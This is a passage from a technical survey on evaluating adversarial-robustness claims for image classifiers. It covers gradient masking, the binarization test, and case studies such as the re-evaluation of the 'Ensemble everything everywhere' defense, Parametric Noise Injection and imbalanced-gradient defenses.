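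Some recent papers still rely on loose readings of the 2018 warning signs. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that its defense passes all five checks it lists, including whether random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. It counts this check as passed because FGSM and PGD fool the model, and *MPD-SGR* uses the same reasoning. But PGD can fool a model on most images and still miss adversarial examples on the rest. The binarization test gives every image a known adversarial example, so the evaluator can count how many the attack misses. When Zhang and colleagues applied the test to the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense, the original attack succeeded on only 60% of images.

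Testing attacks on a shared set of models is less informative for this purpose. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks implementations of gradient-based attacks under identical conditions. A high ranking can help an evaluator choose an attack, but that attack may still fail on a defense with an unusual design.

### Why a pass is not enough

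An attack passes the test by finding adversarial examples in a modified version of the defense that has a new final layer and only two classes. Problems that arise from the original final layer, or from having many classes, can disappear in the test. For instance, an attack that fails on a ten-class defense because it follows the wrong logit has only two logits to deal with in the modified model. Some attacks, such as those that use AutoAttack's DLR loss, which is not defined for two classes, also need changes before they can run on the modified model, so the attack that passes may differ slightly from the one used in the evaluation.

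The planted examples can also be easier to find than the real ones. The new layer is linear in the features and has to isolate a single corner, so its score may rise steadily toward that corner. On the original model, the same attack could climb toward a non-adversarial peak and miss a small adversarial region on the other side of the image. For these reasons, Zimmermann and colleagues present the test as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reliable evaluation.

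If an attack fails the test, its failure to break a defense is no longer a reason to believe the defense is robust. The defense may still be robust, just as a theorem with a flawed proof may still be true.

The test is also hard to apply to some kinds of models. A nearest-neighbor classifier needs a different way to plant the weakness, and a classifier built from generative models may have no practical way. Zimmermann and colleagues advise designers of unusual defenses to build their own version of the test and publish the result with their robustness claims. Designers would then choose the test for their own attack, so readers would also need to see how random search did on it.

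## How do the checks work together on one defense?

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defense that seemed to match the best adversarially trained image classifiers without adversarial training. Three months later, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, ran several standard checks on it and found severe gradient masking. Their first evaluation also contained a mistake that no masking check could have caught.

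### The defense

The defense makes four versions of each 32 × 32 image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels on a side. It adds random noise to each version, enlarges it to full size, and adds noise again. It also shifts each version at random by up to three pixels and slightly changes its contrast and color. A 152-layer ResNet receives all four versions as one image with 12 color channels instead of three.

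The defense also attaches a small linear classifier to each of several intermediate layers and uses the classifiers' predictions. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack fooled the final layer, most earlier layers still favored the right class. But those attacks targeted one layer at a time, and an attacker who knows about the other classifiers can target them all at once.

A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. With a plain average, an attacker could win by making one layer extremely confident in a wrong class. CrossMax limits the influence of any one layer in three steps:

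1. In each layer, subtract that layer's highest score from all of its scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score in any layer.
3. For each class, return the k-th highest score across the layers. The released code uses k = 3.

In this invented example, an attack on a picture of a cat has fooled only layer 4. Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and frog, in that order.

| Layer | Original scores | After step 1 | After step 2 |
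|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 1 | 0, −3, −3 | 0, −3, −1 |
| 2 | 5, 3, 0 | 0, −2, −5 | 0, −2, −3 |
| 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 12, 1 | −12, 0, −11 | −12, 0, −9 |

The third-highest scores are 0 for cat, −2 for dog and −3 for frog, so the defense outputs "cat". Averaging the original scores gives 3.25 for cat and 4.75 for dog, so an averaging defense would output "dog".

CrossMax also makes the gradient less useful. Dog's final score of −2 depends only on layer 2. If the attacker raises layer 2's original score for dog from 3 to 4, the final score rises to −1, but layer 3 then determines the final score, so raising layer 2's score further has no effect. Cat's final score stays at 0 as long as layers 1 to 3 all rank cat first. The gradient in this example doesn't include layers 1 and 4, and the layers that matter change as the attack proceeds, whereas the gradient of an average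 always includes all four layers.

### Why the original evidence looked good

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their models with AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses. At a budget of 8/255, a combination of three networks kept 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100. They list 73.71% and 42.67% for the best models on RobustBench, which were adversarially trained. Light adversarial training raised their own models' accuracy to about 78% and 51%.

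This evidence was weaker than it looked. The CIFAR-10 figure came from 128 images, and AutoAttack's randomized version has no black-box attack. For a single network with CrossMax, the paper reports 53.12% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but 50.00% and 43.75% under the test's two gradient attacks. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 43.75%. The reported figure is probably higher because the program classified the attacked images again with fresh noise and got some of them right.

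The images the attacks produced were more persuasive. Starting from plain gray, 400 gradient steps toward a target class produced recognizable pictures of that class, and the paper shows four for each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Similar attacks on an ordinary network produce something like noise. When the attack started from a photograph and could change each pixel by up to 128/255, it turned a pear into two apples and gave a cloud the snow and outline of a mountain.

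Zhang and colleagues say such pictures seemed reassuring because they show that an attack can make progress against the model, at least when the changes are large, and because earlier researchers had seen the same behavior in robust models.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also checked for masking directly, by replacing the last step of CrossMax with an average. On a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training, robust accuracy fell from 57.81% to 39.06%. They argued that the drop would have been much larger if the step had been masking gradients.

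Each variant faced an attack computed from its own gradients, so this experiment cannot show whether the last step produces the 19-point difference by adding robustness or by hiding adversarial examples. To find out, an evaluator can test the full defense on images that fool the averaging version.

### The diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues trained the defense with its official code. Under AutoAttack, their models kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the results in the defense's code repository. The researchers did not have the larger models that produced the defense paper's best results, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released them.

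The first plots of the loss surface showed very large spikes. Fixing the randomness made the surface much smoother, but it still had a marked dip that could trap an attack. Averaging over many random draws made the broad slope visible, though small spikes remained.

These pictures suggested that randomness was the main cause of the spikes, which was a reason to use EoT. They did not clearly implicate CrossMax. The remaining dip showed that randomness was not the only obstacle, but any part of the model could have caused it.

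The binarization test gave a more definite result. The original attack scored 60%, far below the required 95%, so the reported robust accuracy was untrustworthy, but the test did not show which part of the attack was failing.

Zhang and colleagues found the second cause by replacing CrossMax with a plain average. Attacks on this simplified model reliably lowered its accuracy, which could have meant that CrossMax provided the robustness. They then ran the full defense on the images from these attacks, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 32.6%. Attacking the full defense directly with 500 steps of PGD had lowered it only to 54.0%, so white-box PGD had missed many adversarial examples that the transfer attack found.

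The choice of source model probably helped. The source contained every part of the defense except CrossMax, including the random noise and the intermediate classifiers, whereas Uesato and colleagues used an undefended classifier against the denoiser. Zhang and colleagues mention that another group described a similar attack at about the same time.

The table shows robust accuracy (%) at 8/255 on 100 test images, averaged over ten runs. Each stage from the transfer attack onward adds to the one above it, and the last row comes from the corrected evaluation.

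| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Transfer from the averaging version | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| EoT added | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Further tuning | 11.3 | 14 |

With only 100 images, each figure could be off by several points, but the total drop on CIFAR-10 is about 50 points. Plain PGD lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did, which Zhang and colleagues say is probably because PGD's many steps helped average out the noise. On CIFAR-10, the transfer attack then lowered accuracy by 21 points, while EoT lowered it by only 5. An evaluator who had stopped at the loss-surface pictures would have accounted for the randomness but might never have removed CrossMax.

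The final CIFAR-10 accuracy is close to the 10% expected by chance. The 14% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 1% expected by chance, so some of it may be real robustness. But 14% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and neither the pictures nor the binarization score for the original attack can show how much a better attack would lower it.

### A bug in the re-evaluation

The first version of the study reported lower accuracy, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. The last two stages of its attack fine-tuned the transferred images on the full defense and then repeated the fine-tuning several times. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that he could not reproduce the results and found the reason in the attack's code.

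Within each round, PGD correctly kept its changes within 8/255 of the image it started from. But each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original photograph. After n rounds, the largest possible change was therefore:

‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ n · 8/255

Fort measured changes of about 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and 30.5/255 after four. The default of 20 rounds allowed changes of up to 160/255, more than enough to turn any photograph solid gray. In one attacked image, the changes reached 83/255 and were plainly visible.

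Zhang confirmed the error by email on December 10, 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the study's senior researcher, acknowledged it publicly two days later. That same month, Fort and Lakshminarayanan had a poster on the defense at a NeurIPS workshop. In February 2025, the team published a corrected version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* under the new title *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. The corrected version dropped the two faulty stages, and its final accuracies were higher than the original's by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 points on CIFAR-100.

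The checks for masking detect attacks that are too weak, so they could not have caught an attack that exceeded the perturbation limit. A much simpler check catches that error by comparing each attacked image with the original and confirming that no pixel has changed by more than 8/255. The team now creates the adversarial examples with one script and verifies them with another, so that a mistake in the attack cannot also corrupt the measurement.

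The evidence of masking did not depend on the faulty code. The loss-surface pictures, the 60% binarization score and the transfer result all came from earlier steps, and the transfer figure for CIFAR-10 is the same in both versions.

### Fort's reply

Fort argues that the defense keeps meaningful robustness under a correct attack. He ran his own adaptive attack on a stronger model that combines predictions from all 54 layers used in the original paper, and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. The corrected 14% comes from a smaller model, so the two results are compatible, but the new figure is still less than half of the original paper's 48%. There seems to be no later evaluation of the larger model.

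He also questions whether every successful attack should count against the model. In a lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed the audience two images that his attack had changed by no more than 8/255, along with a short list of possible classes. Most of the audience saw the altered house as a road and the altered sea as a mountain, as the model did. If small changes alter what people see, robust accuracy counts some answers as errors even though people would give the same ones.

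Two images are too few to show how often this happens. A proper experiment would show people many randomly chosen attacked images. It would also show them the unaltered images, because CIFAR-100 photographs are tiny and some are hard to identify before any attack. Even if the effect were common, it would not explain why images from the averaging version fooled the defense when direct PGD failed, since both attacks had the same budget.

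### Recognizable pictures are weak evidence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model is robust if attacks on it typically produce pictures people can interpret, which they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis. Researchers call the property of producing such pictures perceptually aligned gradients. Researchers had found it in adversarially trained networks, and Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it under randomized smoothing, which gains robustness by classifying many noisy copies of an image. But a model with aligned gradients may not be robust, even if every robust model has them.

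*On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) shows that a network's gradients can match the content of an image even when the network is not robust to larger attacks. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at several budgets. The network trained at 1/255 had gradients that matched the image content, and large attacks on the trained networks often made one class look like another, such as a cat becoming a dog. Yet under ten-step PGD at 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 had 4.53% accuracy, compared with 47.37% for the one trained at 8/255.

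A possible explanation comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images. Let u be a small random change to an image, and let u_off be the part of it that leads out of that region. For one of the model's outputs f, they define:

ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² / average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

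They prove that when the changes are very small, a low ρ is equivalent to a gradient that lies almost entirely within the region of natural images, and they argue that this makes the gradient look meaningful to people. But ρ is a ratio, so multiplying the model's output by ten makes the model ten times as sensitive without changing ρ. A low ρ shows that the model reacts mainly to natural-looking changes, but it doesn't show how large a change the model can withstand.

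Deliberately aligning a model's gradients makes it somewhat more robust. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks to have aligned gradients without using adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their ResNet-18 models kept between 7.51% and 23.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, depending on how they defined the desired gradients. An ordinary network kept 0% and an adversarially trained one 37.59%. With a vision transformer, three of the four definitions gave less than 0.3%. Ganz and colleagues conclude that alignment promotes robustness, while Zhang and colleagues cite the same work as a reason not to infer robustness from alignment. The results support both readings, but none of these models comes near the 72% that Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported.

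The pictures were also poor evidence against masking in this defense. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the gray-image attacks as attacks on the multi-resolution network, apparently without CrossMax, so they would not have revealed the masking that CrossMax caused. Like an accuracy curve that ends at zero, a successful attack that makes large changes to the image does not show that the same attack can find adversarial examples within 8/255.

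## Which defenses pass the checks and still fall?

Three of the five warning signs appear when an attack beats one that should be stronger. A fourth appears when an attack does no better with a larger perturbation budget. The unbounded test is the only one whose correct result the evaluator knows in advance, since an attack with no limit should always succeed, but nobody claims robustness at an unlimited budget.

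Comparing attacks cannot reveal an error that they all share. Suppose a defense's accuracy would be 35% under a good FGSM attack, 30% under PGD and 39% under a black-box attack. If a flaw makes each attack miss a further 30% of the images, the measured accuracies become 65%, 60% and 69%. Their order has not changed, so no warning sign appears, even though the measured accuracy under PGD has doubled.

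Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that treat the list as a complete test. They show that the list is not sufficient by presenting a defense that passes all five tests but still masks its gradients.

### Noise that weakens every attack

Their example is Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which adds random noise inside the network every time it classifies an image. The noise goes into the network's weights or into the outputs of its layers. For each value v:

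noisy v = v + α · η

Here η is a random number whose typical size matches the spread of that layer's values, and α is a scale the network learns during adversarial training.

Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without the noise. They attacked each with ten-step PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack on the noisy networks with EoT, averaging the gradient over 25 draws at every step. The table gives accuracy (%) at a budget of 4/255.

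| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | FGSM with EoT | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12 | 61.72 | 50.94 | – | – |
| Noise in the weights | 82.02 | 71.24 | 60.60 | 60.64 | 44.50 |
| Noise in the layer outputs | 82.08 | 67.32 | 55.12 | 56.90 | 42.64 |

Noise in the weights seems to add almost 10 points of robustness under plain PGD, but under PGD with EoT, the same network is 6 points less robust than its noise-free counterpart. All 16 noisy networks in the study did worse than their noise-free counterparts under PGD with EoT, although the difference was less than 2 points on the six vision transformers, where EoT used only five draws.

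The comparison slightly favors the noise-free network, because the attack on it computed far fewer gradients. More steps would probably not close the gap. When Xie and colleagues attacked an ImageNet model at the same perturbation budget, increasing the steps from 10 to 200 lowered its accuracy by only 1.4 points.

The noise makes both FGSM and PGD much weaker than they should be, but PGD still beats FGSM because it uses a new random draw at each step, so some of its errors cancel. FGSM relies on one draw. Suppose a pixel's average gradient is a fifth as large as the random variation between draws, and that variation follows a normal distribution. One draw then gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 draws cuts the variation to a fifth and gives the right sign 84% of the time.

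The evidence that PNI masks gradients is stronger than the evidence that it passes all five tests. Popovic and colleagues cite PNI's designers for the claim that it passes, and their own results confirm only that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks. They also trained new networks with a faster form of adversarial training, so they did not show that any one network passed all five tests and then failed under EoT. The counterexample is therefore less complete than the paper's title suggests, although the missing results would probably have come out in the expected order, since noise also hampers black-box attacks that query the model, and a large enough change to the image can overcome the noise.

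Noise caused similar trouble among the 13 published defenses that *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* broke. Most of their designers had tried adaptive attacks. One defense, ME-Net, deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its designers had looked for masking more thoroughly than most, using PGD with BPDA and random restarts, the score-based SPSA attack, the label-only Boundary Attack and two attacks of their own.

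None of these attacks averaged out the randomness at each step. Restarts repeat the attack with equally unreliable gradients, and both SPSA and the Boundary Attack do poorly against randomized defenses. Using only PGD and BPDA, *On Adaptive Attacks* reproduced the designers' accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 35% for the standard version and 50% for the adversarially trained one. Averaging over 40 random masks per step lowered these to 15% and 32%. The same architecture with adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%, so adding ME-Net made it less robust, probably because the training attack was too weak to produce useful examples. PNI's losses may have the same cause.

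ME-Net's designers reported that both attacks they built specifically for it were less effective than PGD with BPDA. This hinted at a problem, because knowledge of a defense should help an attacker.

Mixup Inference blends each image with randomly chosen images and averages the predictions. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting adversarial examples, which reduced accuracy only to about 57%. But averaging failed attacks rarely produces a successful one. An attack that computed every gradient through the whole blending step reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the network's 42.5% without the defense.

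### A loss that points every attack the wrong way

Attacks can also fail in the same way on a deterministic model. One cause is an imbalance between the part of the gradient that lowers the correct class's logit and the part that raises a wrong class's logit. This imbalance weakens attacks where the two parts point in opposite directions.

*Imbalanced Gradients* illustrates this with a one-dimensional example, and the numbers below follow the same pattern. The attacker can move δ by up to 2 in either direction.

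right logit = 3 − 2δ when −0.5 ≤ δ ≤ 0.5 (4 to the left of this range, 2 to the right)
wrong logit = 1.5 − 1.5δ

At δ = 0, increasing δ slightly lowers the correct logit faster than the wrong one. This narrows the gap between them, so PGD increases δ. At δ = 0.5, the correct logit stops falling while the wrong one continues to fall, so PGD gets stuck there. The correct logit is 2 and the wrong one is 0.75, so the model still answers correctly. FGSM jumps to δ = 2 and also fails. SPSA measures the same gap over a short distance, so it estimates the same slope and moves the same way as PGD.

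At δ = −2, however, the wrong logit is 4.5 and the right one is 4, so the model misclassifies the input. An attack that only maximized the wrong logit would move left from the start and succeed. The paper's attack, Margin Decomposition (MD), therefore begins by optimizing a single logit and alternates between the two across restarts. To get past flat regions, it also starts with steps of twice the budget and gradually shrinks them.

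In an image, the conflict can arise at every pixel. The paper measures it using only the pixels where the two parts of the gradient disagree. Let r₁ be the total size of the combined gradient over the pixels where the wrong logit's part is larger, and r₂ the total over the pixels where the right logit's part is larger. The gradient imbalance ratio is:

GIR = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁)

Four variants of adversarial training had much higher ratios than standard adversarial training, but the ratio is a poor guide to how much accuracy is overstated. A fifth variant, MART, had a higher ratio than sensible adversarial training but was about 12 points more robust under the MD attack.

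The paper reports results for all five tests on the four models. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, converted to accuracy (%). SPSA was run on 1,000 images, and the PGD runs here are shorter than those that produced the accuracies given earlier for the same models.

| Defense | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Transfer | SPSA | Unbounded PGD | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 90.3 | 76.9 | 72.5 | 89.1 | 75.2 | 0 | 45.1 |
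| Feature Scatter | 90.0 | 77.4 | 68.6 | 88.9 | 71.8 | 0 | 42.2 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 90.7 | 71.1 | 61.0 | 90.8 | 64.0 | 0 | 39.4 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 91.5 | 72.7 | 59.9 | 90.1 | 62.1 | 0 | 39.9 |

All four models pass these checks but are far less robust than they appear under PGD. As expected, PGD beats FGSM, the transfer attack and SPSA, and the unbounded attack always succeeds. Random sampling found no adversarial examples in 100,000 tries on each of 1,000 images that had survived PGD.

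Neither black-box attack was a useful comparison. The transfer attack used images made for undefended models and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so it could hardly have beaten PGD on any defense. SPSA was strong enough but used a loss with the same imbalance. With the two-stage loss from the MD attack, SPSA lowered accuracy to 59.7% on Adversarial Interpolation, 54.4% on Feature Scatter and 51.2% on sensible adversarial training. It beat PGD by 9 to 14 points, a clear warning sign. A black-box check is therefore more informative if its loss differs from the white-box attack's.

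More computation did not help PGD much. With 400 steps and 100 restarts, it still left accuracy 16 to 26 points higher than MD did. The toy example suggests that restarts help little because the misleading slope covers much of the region and leads the attack in the same wrong direction from most starting points.

Three of the four defenses use label smoothing, which trains a model to spread some of its confidence evenly over the wrong classes. This can shrink the gradients of the wrong logits. To test whether label smoothing causes the imbalance, the paper compares otherwise identical networks trained with and without it. Label smoothing raised an ordinary network's accuracy under PGD from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under MD stayed at 0%. For an adversarially trained network, it raised accuracy under PGD from 45.32% to 51.15% and left accuracy under MD almost unchanged (44.70% and 44.54%).

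These four models passed the five tests, but AutoAttack, a standard evaluation, reduced their accuracy to between 34% and 37%, lower than MD alone did. The paper is right that the 2018 checks cannot detect imbalanced gradients, but an evaluator using AutoAttack would have found the error without a new attack.

A loss can also fail because it rewards the wrong outcome. Asymmetrical adversarial training, another of the 13 defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks*, trains one detector per class to recognize genuine images of that class and reject altered images of other classes. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and the defense accepts the image only if that label's detector gives it a high enough score.

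The designers had attacked the detectors separately, written a loss for attacking the combined system, and shown that unbounded attacks on the detectors produced recognizable pictures. The re-evaluators at first expected the defense to hold. But once an image was misclassified, the designers' loss raised the highest score among all the wrong-class detectors. If the classifier labeled a cat as a dog, the attack might use up its budget on the truck detector, although only the dog detector could accept the image.

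*On Adaptive Attacks* replaced this loss with one that targets one class, first fooling the classifier into giving that label and then raising only that class's detector score. Repeating the attack for every class lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of genuine images. A second version of the defense picks the class whose detector scores highest, and its robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. In that version, the original loss had raised the wrong detectors' scores without lowering the right one's, so the attack could raise every score equally without changing the predicted class.

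A defense can pass the checks and still fall when the attack used to evaluate it maximizes the wrong quantity. The gradients may be sound, and the optimizer can work correctly at every perturbation budget and number of steps, so tests for gradient masking are a poor way to find the mistake.

### Comparison attacks that are too weak

Some defenses pass because the attacks compared are all weak versions of the same method. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) trains networks to keep classes far apart. An extra loss, applied at several depths in the network, pulls an image's internal features toward a learned center for its class and pushes them away from the centers of other classes. This is meant to stop a small change to the image from moving its features into another class's region.

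Their paper's section on obfuscated gradients covers four of the five signs. Iterative attacks beat FGSM, transfer attacks did worse than white-box ones, larger budgets lowered accuracy, and accuracy fell to 0% when the budget was unlimited. They did not report random sampling or any attack that queries the model. The version trained on PGD examples had 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack. At a budget of 0.03, its accuracy was 74.9% under FGSM and 46.7% under PGD. Its accuracy was 88.8% on adversarial images transferred from an ordinary VGG-19, an older convolutional network.

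The PGD attack took ten steps of a tenth of the budget ε from a random starting point, which moves the pixels too little. A pixel that starts at random between −ε and +ε is on average ε away from the edge its gradient points to, and ten steps can move it at most ε. Even if no gradient changed sign, only about half the pixels would reach that edge.

The transfer attack was also weak, lowering the model's accuracy by only 3 points. Images made for two adversarially trained networks lowered accuracy to about 72%, still far above the white-box result. *On Adaptive Attacks* warns that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy, such as the 46.7% claimed here.

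Mustafa and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that targeted their special loss together with cross-entropy. It lowered accuracy under PGD by only about 2 points, which they took as a sign of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks* treats a similar result for Mixup Inference as a warning sign, because an attack built for a defense should usually do much better than one that ignores it.

Zimmermann and colleagues later compared three attacks on this defense:

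| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, as in the original evaluation | 32.32 |
| AutoPGD | 8.16 |
| FAB | 0.71 |

The first figure does not match any of the three CIFAR-10 results that Mustafa and colleagues report for PGD (27.2%, 42.5% and 46.7%, depending on the training), so the two teams may have used different models or settings. The drop from PGD to FAB is large regardless of which original result the first figure should match.

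FAB, the third gradient-based attack in AutoAttack, first finds a misclassified image at any distance and then tries to bring it within the budget. When Zimmermann and colleagues made their binarization test harder for this defense, PGD and AutoPGD found fewer of the planted examples, but FAB still found them all. They do not explain the difference. Separating the classes may have made the model extremely confident, which would weaken attacks that use cross-entropy, as happened with the ballot classifiers.

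Running many attacks does not help if they resemble one another. The designers of the ensemble diversity defense tested it with PGD, with BIM (PGD without the random start) and with a version that adds momentum. All three used ten steps of a tenth of the budget. According to *On Adaptive Attacks*, if one of these fails, the others probably will too. Its own evaluation at a budget of 0.01 started from a reported accuracy of 48%:

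| Change to the attack | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Step size tripled | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| Three repetitions | 7 |
| Brendel & Bethge attack added | 5 |
| That attack repeated on the survivors | 0 |

Like the Boundary Attack, the Brendel & Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original, which makes it a better check than another variant of PGD. Two results in the original paper had already looked odd. The ensemble appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network (30.4% against 27.8% at a budget of 0.02), and BIM tended to beat PGD, although the two differ only in where they start.

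### Two obstacles at once

The most extreme case combines a front end that misleads gradient attacks with randomness that blocks black-box ones. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* put a small image-denoising network in front of a frozen classifier and trained it on adversarial examples for at most one epoch, with a very low learning rate. The combined network had almost the same accuracy on clean images as the original classifier and resisted PGD almost completely. This worked every time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

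The front end returns nearly the same image it receives, so it can hardly be removing adversarial changes. A function can stay close to its input and still have a very different slope. For a single pixel value x between 0 and 1, take:

f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(5000x)

The second term changes the pixel by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. But the slope of f is 1 + 5·cos(5000x), which ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative for about 44% of pixel values. An attacker who follows the sign of this slope does little better than chance, while one who ignores the front end gets the right sign every time. The paper does not establish that its front ends work this way, but it found no numerical errors in their gradients, and their extreme values were one or two orders of magnitude larger than an ordinary network's.

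Black-box attacks easily get around the front end, so the paper also presents a randomized ensemble of three such networks, where a different network may answer each query. When the network changes between queries, the scores can change for reasons unrelated to the Square attack's latest perturbation, so the attack keeps some perturbations that don't help and discards some that do.

The table gives accuracy (%) for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. All four models are 91% or 92% accurate without an attack. BPDA here means computing gradients as if the front end were absent.

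| Model | PGD | Square | PGD with estimated gradients | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0 | 1 | 3 | – |
| One network with a front end | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Three ordinary networks, chosen at random | 2 | 76 | 66 | – |
| Three networks with front ends, chosen at random | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

Of the two attacks, the front end stops only PGD and randomness stops only Square, so combining the two defenses stops both. PGD breaks the ordinary ensemble because its three networks share an architecture, so an image that fools one usually fools the others.

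The effect was larger when the frozen classifiers had been adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255. The next table gives accuracy (%) on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 as each group of attacks is added. The last column gives accuracy under a separate transfer attack that runs AutoPGD on the classifier without its front end.

| Model | No attack | Gradient attacks | Square added | Transfer |
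|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95.2 | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Randomized ensemble | 94.4 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

The 90.8% robust accuracy came from an extended AutoAttack that averaged gradients over the ensemble's randomness and then ran Square. The best model on RobustBench at the time had 71.1%. The transfer attack succeeded because its source model was the defense without the part that masked the gradients. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea when they removed CrossMax from the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defense.

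The front end made the averaged gradients useless, since the extended AutoAttack still worked against randomness alone. On adversarially trained ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, the attack reduced accuracy to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average for the three networks when each was attacked separately with PGD.

This defense would have failed a careful check of the warning signs. Models with front ends kept nonzero accuracy even at a budget of 1. On the single network, Square also lowered accuracy by 51 points more than the gradient attacks did. On the ensemble, the difference was only 1.6 points, or eight of the 500 images. RobustBench would flag a difference of that size, but it does not accept randomized models. An evaluator elsewhere who looked only at the final accuracy would have concluded that this was one of the most robust classifiers ever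 reported.

Evaluators can also create such randomness by accident. A PyTorch model left in training mode may continue to apply dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model. It then behaves much like a randomized ensemble and can weaken black-box attacks in the same way.

### Would a longer checklist help?

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with EoT to the five tests, but warn that the tests would still miss some masking. Adding them would have exposed PNI and ME-Net. It would not have helped for models with imbalanced gradients, because they are not random, or for the ensemble with front ends, which kept 92.4% accuracy against attacks that already used EoT.

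Adding AutoAttack would have caught more of these defenses. It exposed the models with imbalanced gradients, and it contains the FAB attack that broke Mustafa and colleagues' defense. But its extended version failed on the ensemble, and no version can supply the special loss that a defense with detectors needs. *On Adaptive Attacks* concludes that evaluators cannot automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses. It also found that the necessary techniques already existed. The attacks that worked were generally simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

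Careful readers could have caught some of the 13 failures from the published results alone. Three of the defenses, including the ECOC ensemble, still showed some robustness at a perturbation budget where they should have had none. *On Adaptive Attacks* found no clear red flags for a detector based on logit statistics, partly because the detector's paper reported little beyond detection rates. A defense can therefore pass a checklist because its designers published too few results to reveal a problem.

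These cases don't show how often the tests miss a flawed evaluation. Researchers chose most of the defenses because they suspected a problem or wanted to illustrate a type of failure. Nobody has applied all five tests to a random sample of published defenses and then attacked each one thoroughly.

The tests can also help an evaluator who has a strong adaptive attack decide whether to keep improving it. *On Adaptive Attacks* lowered the accuracy of asymmetrical adversarial training to 11% and 37%. Raising the number of PGD steps to 200 and the restarts to 10 lowered accuracy by only one more point. The defense was also simple, with no obvious source of masking, and the attack's loss matched its goal. The paper therefore judged a much better attack unlikely, while acknowledging that its evidence was empirical, not a proof.

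## When does a warning sign point to something other than masking?

A warning sign shows that an attack did worse than it should have. Masking is one possible cause, but the attack may also have taken too few steps or used the wrong step size, the evaluator's code may contain a mistake, or the test set may be too small to show which attack is stronger. In these cases the model's gradients may be fine. Sometimes the measured robust accuracy is also about right, and the sign is a false alarm.

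Pintor and colleagues deliberately chose thresholds that make their tests sensitive, because they consider missing a flawed evaluation far worse than flagging a sound one. Their unbounded-attack test flags a model if the attack fails on even one of ten images, so an attack that failed on 5% of all images would trigger it 40% of the time.

### Six robust models that failed the unbounded test

Pintor and colleagues applied this test to six published defenses, all forms of adversarial training, using APGD with cross-entropy and DLR losses. With each loss, the unbounded attack failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. Gomes ran unbounded PGD on networks from three of the same papers, probably the same ones Pintor and colleagues tested, and reduced all three to 0.0% accuracy.

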